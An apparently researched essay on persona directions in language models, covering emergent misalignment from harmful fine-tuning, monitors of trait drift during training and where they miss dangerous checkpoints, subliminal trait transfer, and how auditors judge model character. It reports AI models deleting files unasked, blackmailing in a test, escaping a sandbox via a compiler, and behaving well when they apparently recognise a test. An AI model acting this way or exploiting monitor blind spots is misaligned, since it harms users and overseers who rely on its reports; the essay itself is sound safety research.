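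Different kinds of harmful training probably don't all share a single "evil" axis. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, built misalignment directions from Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. After correcting for activations varying more along some directions than others, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. Repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise isn't the main reason for the low overlap. Nadaf reports an overlap of 0.90 between models with different harmful training, but that figure compares their overall shifts in activation, without the same correction.

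The training method also matters. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, because it uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Drake and Eberstadt used both methods to train on the same insecure code, and found misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In their main test, LoRA moved the model towards the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. In a second test, both moved it away, but full fine-tuning moved it further.

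One suggested explanation is that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn only the narrow task, while LoRA takes the easier route of learning a general character that produces the same behavior. But training on bad medical advice caused widespread misalignment with both methods, so this explanation can't cover every kind of harmful data.

Persona features are a small part of what fine-tuning changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four open models and categorized the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a prompt or conversation. The features that fell included some for refusal, crisis response and the identity of an assistant.

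The resulting disposition can also depend on the situation. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, hid misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. Fine-tuning can therefore produce something like an if-then profile, so the rapid recovery that Wang and colleagues saw may be less complete than it looks.

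### Measuring movement during fine-tuning

Researchers can see when a disposition appears by fixing a set of directions before fine-tuning and measuring the model's activations along them during training. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. They built each direction from the original model's activations at the last input token under contrasting system prompts.

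Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, such as a request for advice about loneliness or a question about favourite music. They averaged the activations and calculated how far the reading for each trait had moved:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

Here $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$, $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning, and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, scaled to length 1. The seven entries, one per trait, form the drift vector. If the harmlessness reading falls from 2.0 to 1.4, its entry is −0.6. Because the prompts stay the same and call for no particular character, the drift vector measures changes in the model's default level of each trait.

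Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA on insecure code, bad medical advice, a partly harmful "jailbroken" dataset and ordinary maths problems. In a principal component analysis of the 48 final drift vectors, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this axis mostly lowered the readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and raised the reading for power-seeking. Leaving out any one dataset hardly changed the axis (cosines of at least 0.989).

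Some of that 78.6% could come from overlap between the seven directions, since a model that moves away from harmlessness also moves away from any similar direction. But after the researchers corrected for the overlap, the main axis still accounted for 67 to 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

The main axis doesn't measure misalignment by itself. In Llama and Gemma, training on maths moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Two Llama runs ended equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The runs differed in how individual traits had moved, which their position on the axis doesn't capture.

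The researchers therefore trained a monitor for each model that uses all seven entries to predict the rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs with three new datasets. The actual rate exceeded 6% at 217 checkpoints. The best version missed 4 of these (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms among the other 251 (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989, which means a randomly chosen checkpoint above the 6% threshold would get a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen one from the rest 98.9% of the time.

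They also compared it with simpler monitors, including one that used a single "evil" direction built by the persona-vector method:

| What the monitor uses | Prediction method | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
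| "Evil" direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance along the main axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total movement in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can use combinations of inputs that a linear formula can't. The seven directions clearly outperformed the "evil" direction only with a method of this kind; with a linear formula, their AUROCs were almost the same. The advantage of using seven directions therefore seems to come from the pattern they form together. The total distance the activations had moved, which involves no trait, also ranked checkpoints better than the "evil" direction did.

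The choice of traits still makes some difference. A random forest using seven directions for qualities such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% using seven random directions. However, the traits that mattered most differed from model to model. A fall in the "harmlessness" reading is therefore useful as part of a pattern, but it isn't a dependable measure of harmlessness.

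Harmless training can also cause a lot of drift. In another experiment, the researchers took a dataset of dangerous sports advice, had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions, and trained separate copies of each model on the two versions. In Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. The models trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7 to 26% for those trained on dangerous ones. The monitor distinguished the two groups fairly well, missing 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

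The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, sixteen at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The monitor's practical use is to avoid running a full behavioural test at every checkpoint.

The monitor also depends heavily on the conditions in which researchers calibrated it. With full fine-tuning, drift reached its full size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so the distance no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed all the dangerous checkpoints. Recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

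Even rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. The AUROC barely changed, so the monitor still ranked the checkpoints correctly, but 6% was no longer the right threshold. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable when a model was already misaligned at the start.

Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that persona directions can track lasting differences between versions of a model. Readings averaged over enough neutral prompts predict how a checkpoint will behave on different questions. But a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its harmful training data might look normal on all 115 prompts.

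### How a temporary push becomes a lasting shift

Fine-tuning can give a model a new trait even when the training text has nothing to do with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. The student was another copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and it came to prefer owls too.

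Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single direction accounts for much of this effect. They calculated two shifts in the residual stream, each averaged over the same prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \overline{h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)}$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \overline{h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)}$$

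The teacher's shift comes from its system prompt and lasts only while the prompt is present. The student's shift comes from training, since both terms in the second formula use the same neutral prompt. The cosine between the two shifts rose steadily during training. For students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait prompt, it stayed at about 0.1.

Several interventions suggest that the shift causes the new preference. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers left the student with almost none of the trait, even though the trait prompt was still there. Steering the teacher with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ instead of the prompt did give the student the trait. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed over half of the new preference but not all of it, so one direction isn't the whole explanation.

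The teacher's shift slightly changes the probability of each number it writes. A student with the same original weights, trained on those numbers, learns the same shift because it helps predict them. The signal from each example is weak but consistent. Suppose each training step moves the student 0.1 units along $v_{\text{teacher}}$ on average, with random variation of 1 unit. After 100 steps, the expected movement and the typical random movement are both 10 units. After 1,000 steps, the expected movement is 100 units, while the typical random movement is about 32.

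This also explains why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that students usually acquired more of the preference when $v_{\text{teacher}}$ worked better for steering (rank correlation 0.75). Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and students didn't learn to prefer those either. Students even learned random directions from teachers steered along them, although this didn't give them a recognisable trait. Transfer between different models generally fails, probably because a shift affects number sequences differently in each model.

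The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen 2.5 7B. It appeared with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, and only with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. With a simpler optimiser, a few parameters with very large gradients obscured the signal.

Even so, the experiment shows how a state can become a disposition. In the earlier formula $h = f_W(c)$, the teacher's shift comes from the context $c$, and the student's comes from the weights $W$. The teacher's response to one situation, $s_p(X)$, has become part of the student's stable level, $\tau_p$. The student recreates the shift in each new conversation rather than storing the teacher's activations.

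A state should become a disposition, on this account, when it affects the training data but the student's context doesn't supply it. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{shift the weights learn} \approx \text{shift behind the training data} - \text{shift the context or steering supplies}$$

Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 5 units along some direction. Without steering, the whole shift has to come from changes to the weights. If researchers steer the model by 5 units in that direction during training, the weights don't need to change to produce the shift, and the model should be normal once the steering stops. If they steer it 3 units the other way, the we
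changes have to produce a shift of 8 units, all of which remains after the steering stops.

Results on emergent misalignment fit this rule. Chen and colleagues prevented models from acquiring a trait by steering them towards it during fine-tuning. Prompts that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour have a similar effect. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, they cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Random steering of the same strength caused no increase.

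The rule is still incomplete because it doesn't predict whether training will produce a general shift or a narrow solution to the task. Full fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have produced a narrow solution.

The same process could matter when a developer trains a model on transcripts from an earlier copy. If the earlier copy wrote them in an unusual state, the new model might acquire that state as a default, even if the text looks harmless. Blank and colleagues passed a happiness direction from teacher to student, so the process isn't limited to favourite animals. But they applied the push throughout the data, whereas ordinary emotion readings rise and fall with the text. If a model becomes desperate only after repeated failures, a copy trained on its transcripts might learn to become desperate only in those circumstances.

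## What an audit of model character can conclude

An auditor usually gets a finished model and has to describe its character before the public uses it. Zeng and colleagues tried this by mapping persona directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They believe this is the broadest such map so far.

### A map of 53 traits

The list covers 17 traits of clinicians (such as empathy and premature reassurance), 19 general traits, 8 of primary-school teachers and 9 of agents that carry out tasks. For each trait, the researchers built a direction by the standard method. The model then answered questions without steering and with steering at five strengths, applied to several layers one at a time. gpt-oss-20b scored every answer for the trait from 0 to 100.

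Two numbers determine a trait's label. One is $B$, the average score without steering. The other is the average rise under the strongest steering:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(s_{\ell,\max}-s_{\ell,0}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers tested, and $s_{\ell,0}$ and $s_{\ell,\max}$ are the average scores at layer $\ell$ without steering and with the strongest steering.

| Label | $B$ | $\Delta$ |
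|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable direction |

Under the rule, a trait that rises from 40 to 75 is classed as steerable, but one that starts at 95 can only be classed as natural, because it has just 5 points left to gain. A fall also meets the "10 or less" condition, as a small rise does. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by an average of 27 points, which counts the same as no change.

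| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (and no direction for "evil") |
| Teacher (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The broad pattern is more reliable than any single label. Moving the cut-off for $\Delta$ by 5 points changed up to 10 of the 53 labels in each model, although moving the cut-off for $B$ by the same amount changed none. The researchers count optimism in gpt-oss-20b as steerable, but its score started at 76.0 and rose by 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions.

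They also asked a psychologist, who had not seen the results, which of the 17 clinical traits are desirable. The psychologist marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six traits were natural in both models, including empathy, emotional containment and epistemic humility, and the psychologist had marked all six as desirable. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory stance, which means preferring open questions to quick conclusions. It was not natural in either model, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. The traits that were natural in both models therefore matched the psychologist's judgments in 16 of 17 cases.

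All six natural traits were among the seven desirable ones, which is unlikely to be luck. If the six had fallen at random among the 17 traits, the chance of this would be 7 in 12,376. But some of the names, such as "over-pathologizing" and "boundary-violating", make it obvious that the trait is undesirable, and almost any polite assistant would score low on those. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural, although the paper's text describes all ten as steerable while its table lists one clinical trait in each model as intractable.

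Calling a trait "intractable" means that the method failed, which is weak evidence about what the model could do. gpt-oss-20b refused to portray "evil", so the researchers took a direction for it from a public copy of the model that someone had fine-tuned to put finishing the task above honesty and consent. Adding this direction to the original model gave an average "evil" score of 61.6 at the best setting, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 48.6, so most answers must have scored close to 0 or 100. Where the model still refused, it wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards something harmful, then changed course.

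Every test in the map consists of one question and one answer, so the map can't show whether a trait lasts through a long conversation. Two clinical traits concern noticing and repairing a strained relationship, which a single message can only simulate. One of the humour questions is "Tell me a joke", so a model that follows instructions will score as humorous however it usually writes. The questions for agents end with requests such as "How would you proceed?", so a high score for ethics shows only that the model can describe an ethical plan.

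Zeng and colleagues leave to future work whether the map transfers to other models and whether it still holds after fine-tuning. The two models already differ considerably on the general traits. For now, the map describes two specific model versions answering isolated questions.

### What each answer would license

Any further conclusion an auditor can draw depends on what kind of thing the direction captures. If it captures a trait in the strict sense, a modest sample of situations is enough. Suppose readings from two kinds of conversation correlate at 0.8 across models. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages over three kinds of conversation would correlate at about 0.92 with averages over three other kinds. The auditor could then report one score per model and write "B is more sycophantic than A" without listing the circumstances.

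If the direction captures a state, a low score before release means only that the model was not sycophantic in the conversations tested. Someone would have to keep measuring it while people use the model, and the audit report should specify what reading triggers an alarm and who responds. *The Assistant Axis* supports at least some monitoring, because it found that post-training ties models only loosely to their default character.

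If a model has an if-then profile, an auditor can predict its behavior only by kind of situation. They would have to sample each kind several times and report the results in a table. A suitable finding would be "this model flatters users who confide in it, but not users who ask for code". A hospital and a software company could then each read the columns that match their own uses.

### A worked example

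The following readings are invented. Suppose an auditor measures sycophancy in three models on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer fine-tuned all three from the same base model, so the auditor can use one direction for all of them.

| Model | Coding | Medical | Therapy | Philosophy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
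| Mean | 25 | 35 | 55 | 45 | 40 |

To measure the total variation, we square each reading's distance from the overall mean of 40 and add up the results. This gives a sum of squares of 2,600.

For the models' share, we replace every reading with its model's mean. A's four readings are then 10 below the overall mean, B's are equal to it and C's are 10 above:

$$4 \times (10^2 + 0^2 + 10^2) = 800$$

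That is 31% of the total. For the situations' share, we replace every reading with the mean for its kind of conversation:

$$3 \times (15^2 + 5^2 + 15^2 + 5^2) = 1500$$

That is 58%. The two sets of means can't predict the remaining 300, or 12% (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding). For example, C's mean is 10 above the overall mean and therapy's is 15 above it, so we would expect C to score 65 in therapy, but it scores 55.

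Situations account for the largest share of the variation, mostly because all three models score higher in therapy and lower in coding. B scores exactly 10 points above A in every situation, so a single score is enough to compare those two. A single score works less well for C, whose sycophancy changes little across situations. C is the most sycophantic model on average, but B is the most sycophantic in therapy. For a company whose users want only code and therapy, B is the worse choice if more than five-sixths of the conversations are therapy, and C is worse otherwise.

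The percentages also depend on which situations the auditor picks. If the auditor used only the medical and philosophy columns, the models would account for 73% of the variation and the situations for 27%, with nothing left over. The same three models would seem to have clearly stable traits, and the auditor would not learn that B overtakes C in therapy.

The 12% also combines the models' individual responses to particular situations with the random variation between conversations. With one reading per cell, no calculation can separate them. If each reading has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error adds $(3-1)(4-1)\sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2$ to the remainder on average. A standard deviation of about 7 points would therefore produce the whole 300 without any real difference in how the models respond.

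Errors of that size are quite possible. For the 22 traits where Zeng and colleagues kept the individual scores, scores under identical steering conditions had a standard deviation of about 15 on average. Those are a judge's scores of single answers, so they are only a rough guide to readings. If single conversations varied as much, B's 5-point lead over C in therapy would mean nothing. The auditor would need about 72 therapy conversations with each model to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2.5 points, half the size of the lead:

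$$15 \times \sqrt{2/72} = 2.5$$

The spread within each cell would then estimate the noise directly, and subtracting its contribution would leave the real interaction. The repeats should be new conversations with different users and problems, because running one prompt 72 times would show only how the model responds to that prompt.

### Checking what a reading means

The example assumes that the reading indicates sycophancy in all four columns. A direction's meaning can change with the model's role, so the auditor has to check this assumption in each role and task. One way is to collect answers from each, have people score them for sycophancy, and see whether the readings rank the answers in the same order. The auditor also has to compare steering along the direction with steering along random directions of the same length. Zeng and colleagues did not make that comparison, so some of the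 rises on their map may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the tests the company ran on the new model, gives a good reason not to rely on one task. The researchers took coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut each session off just before that step and let an earlier version of the model continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. In the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, steering towards "calm" had eliminated the blackmail. The models differed as well as the tasks, but an auditor who had seen only the blackmail result might have recommended an adjustment that made the coding agent more destructive.

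Readings also need to agree with behaviour. For the same card, the researchers asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared emotion readings with a judge's scores for the emotion each answer expressed. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. Assuming normal distributions, this means the readings would rank a pair of answers in the same order as the judge 56 to 65% of the time. The readings may not be at fault, because in some of the disagreements the model described a negative emotion without expressing it, which affected the reading but not the judge's score. An auditor has to read the answers where the two measures disagree before deciding which to believe.

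A judge can be wrong too, and gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers in the 53-trait map. Feng and colleagues had several models rescore the steered answers and found the same ceilings and resistant traits each time. These results are therefore less likely to come from one judge's errors, though the judges could share a bias.

Auditors need to repeat all of these checks after a model is updated. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy and hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, so a character report on the older model would be misleading about the newer one. A direction found in the older model might also be misleading, because new training can move the direction or the normal range of readings along it. Trait-space monitoring lost accuracy even when the researchers only reworded the prompts that defined the traits.

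A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the company originally announced in Fable 5's system card that hidden safeguards, possibly including steering vectors, would limit help with frontier model development. The company reversed this within 48 hours. An auditor testing a deployed product would need to know about any such steering, because the results would reflect both the weights and the steering.

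### What successful steering leaves open

Anthropic's *persona vectors* web page, which introduces the method, presents steering as a way to validate a direction. Steering is a sensible test of whether the direction can control the model, but a weaker test of whether it can measure the model, because Venkatesh and Kurapath proved that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable.

Adding a direction $v_0$ that doesn't affect the output leaves the effect of steering unchanged but changes the reading by $h\cdot v_0$ (ignoring the rescaling for length). That amount may vary between conversations for reasons unrelated to the trait, and a steering experiment can't detect it. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional", since steering still works.

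A persona direction is not arbitrary despite this result, because the standard method takes the difference between two averages, which gives one vector for any given set of answers. But anyone who uses that vector for readings has to validate the readings separately, on scored answers that weren't used to build it.

The number of such directions in real models is less certain. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably along only 59 of 4,096 dimensions, and they treat the rest as directions without effect. However, pushing activations along one of these remaining dimensions could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the lack of effect.

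Their own data give a reason for doubt. They added a perpendicular direction of the same length to each steering vector and measured the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens. The extra direction changed these scores 54 to 105% as much as the original steering had, even though classifiers for traits such as politeness detected little difference in the text. This is a separate worry for an auditor, because a direction can pass a test for one trait while also changing things the test doesn't measure.

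Steering tests in several situations should help distinguish candidate directions, because which directions affect the output depends on the text so far. Suppose only the first coordinate affects the output in coding conversations, and only the second does in therapy conversations. The directions (3, 4) and (3, −4) would then have identical effects in coding and opposite effects in therapy, so testing in both would tell them apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, many other candidates would probably remain.

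### How developers use persona directions

The Mythos Preview card uses persona directions mainly to explain behaviour. In the experiment on destructive actions, steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer such actions. This can help a developer understand why an agent is reckless, but it doesn't measure how cautious the model is.

During training, Anthropic also monitored sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it). The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts and filtered out those in which Claude was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. About one ordinary transcript in a hundred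 will exceed the threshold for any given feature, so the system will regularly raise false alarms. Monitoring a momentary state looks roughly like this in practice, and most of the work is finding out what each high activation was about.

Some features had opposite effects in different contexts. Strengthening a feature related to breaking rules sometimes made a violation more likely. At other times it made the violation more noticeable to the model, which then refused. A high reading could therefore come before either a violation or a refusal.

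Anthropic relies on behaviour to assess character itself. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios. A judge model scores each session on several dozen qualities, including warmth, condescension and sycophancy. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than recent models but also less warm than Mythos 5.

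Each of these scores is an average over all the scenarios, like the right-hand column of the worked example. Anthropic notes that the absolute values partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. The card partly breaks down misaligned behaviour by situation, with separate results for coding sandboxes and graphical interfaces, but it has no such breakdown for warmth. Two other scores bear more directly on stability. "Behavior consistency" measures how similarly the model acts when the same or a similar scenario is rerun, and "character drift" measures the loss of good traits in very long interactions.

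Outside evaluators can measure a model along a persona direction only if they have access to its activations, which is why Zeng and colleagues needed open models. Without that access, they have to watch what the model does. While testing Fable 5.1, one of the company's partners noticed that the model had used a compiler to retrieve files from outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. The partner did not need a direction for a named trait to discover this behavior.

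### The case for testing behaviour instead

Zeng and colleagues' results support behavioural tests, though that was not their aim. Their full procedure takes about 13 GPU-hours per trait, so they also tried a shortcut. They called a trait natural if the unsteered answers scored 70 or more, intractable if the model refused to write examples of it, and steerable otherwise. The shortcut gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is automatic because both methods use the same cut-off of 70, but a judge reading ordinary answers could have produced most of the classification without persona directions.

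Behavioural tests also measure what users will experience. If a model flatters people in therapy-like conversations, the flattery matters whatever the persona-direction reading is, and an auditor can demonstrate it to someone who doesn't know what the residual stream is. A behavioural score doesn't depend on one model's activation space, so auditors can use it to compare unrelated models. For a routine report on character, these advantages seem decisive to me.

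Most weaknesses of behavioural testing are gaps in coverage. If a behaviour occurred in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 randomly chosen sessions would have only about a one-in-three chance of catching it. Anthropic designs its scenarios to find problems, which improves the odds, but still considers very rare behaviours an inherent limitation of such tests. It also lists limited coverage of very long interactions, languages other than English and teams of agents, and a model's character might change in any of these settings.

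A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The September card checks for this with a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In one scenario, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and encouraging contact with friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but several of the descriptions called the conversation a graded exercise, one of them a "reward-model scoring example".

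These descriptions can be wrong, and the model might have been just as careful with a real person, but an auditor can't tell from the transcript alone. The auditor could fairly report that the model treated a dependent user well in a simulation. Saying that it has a lasting disposition to do so would require evidence from real use, or better evidence from inside the model.
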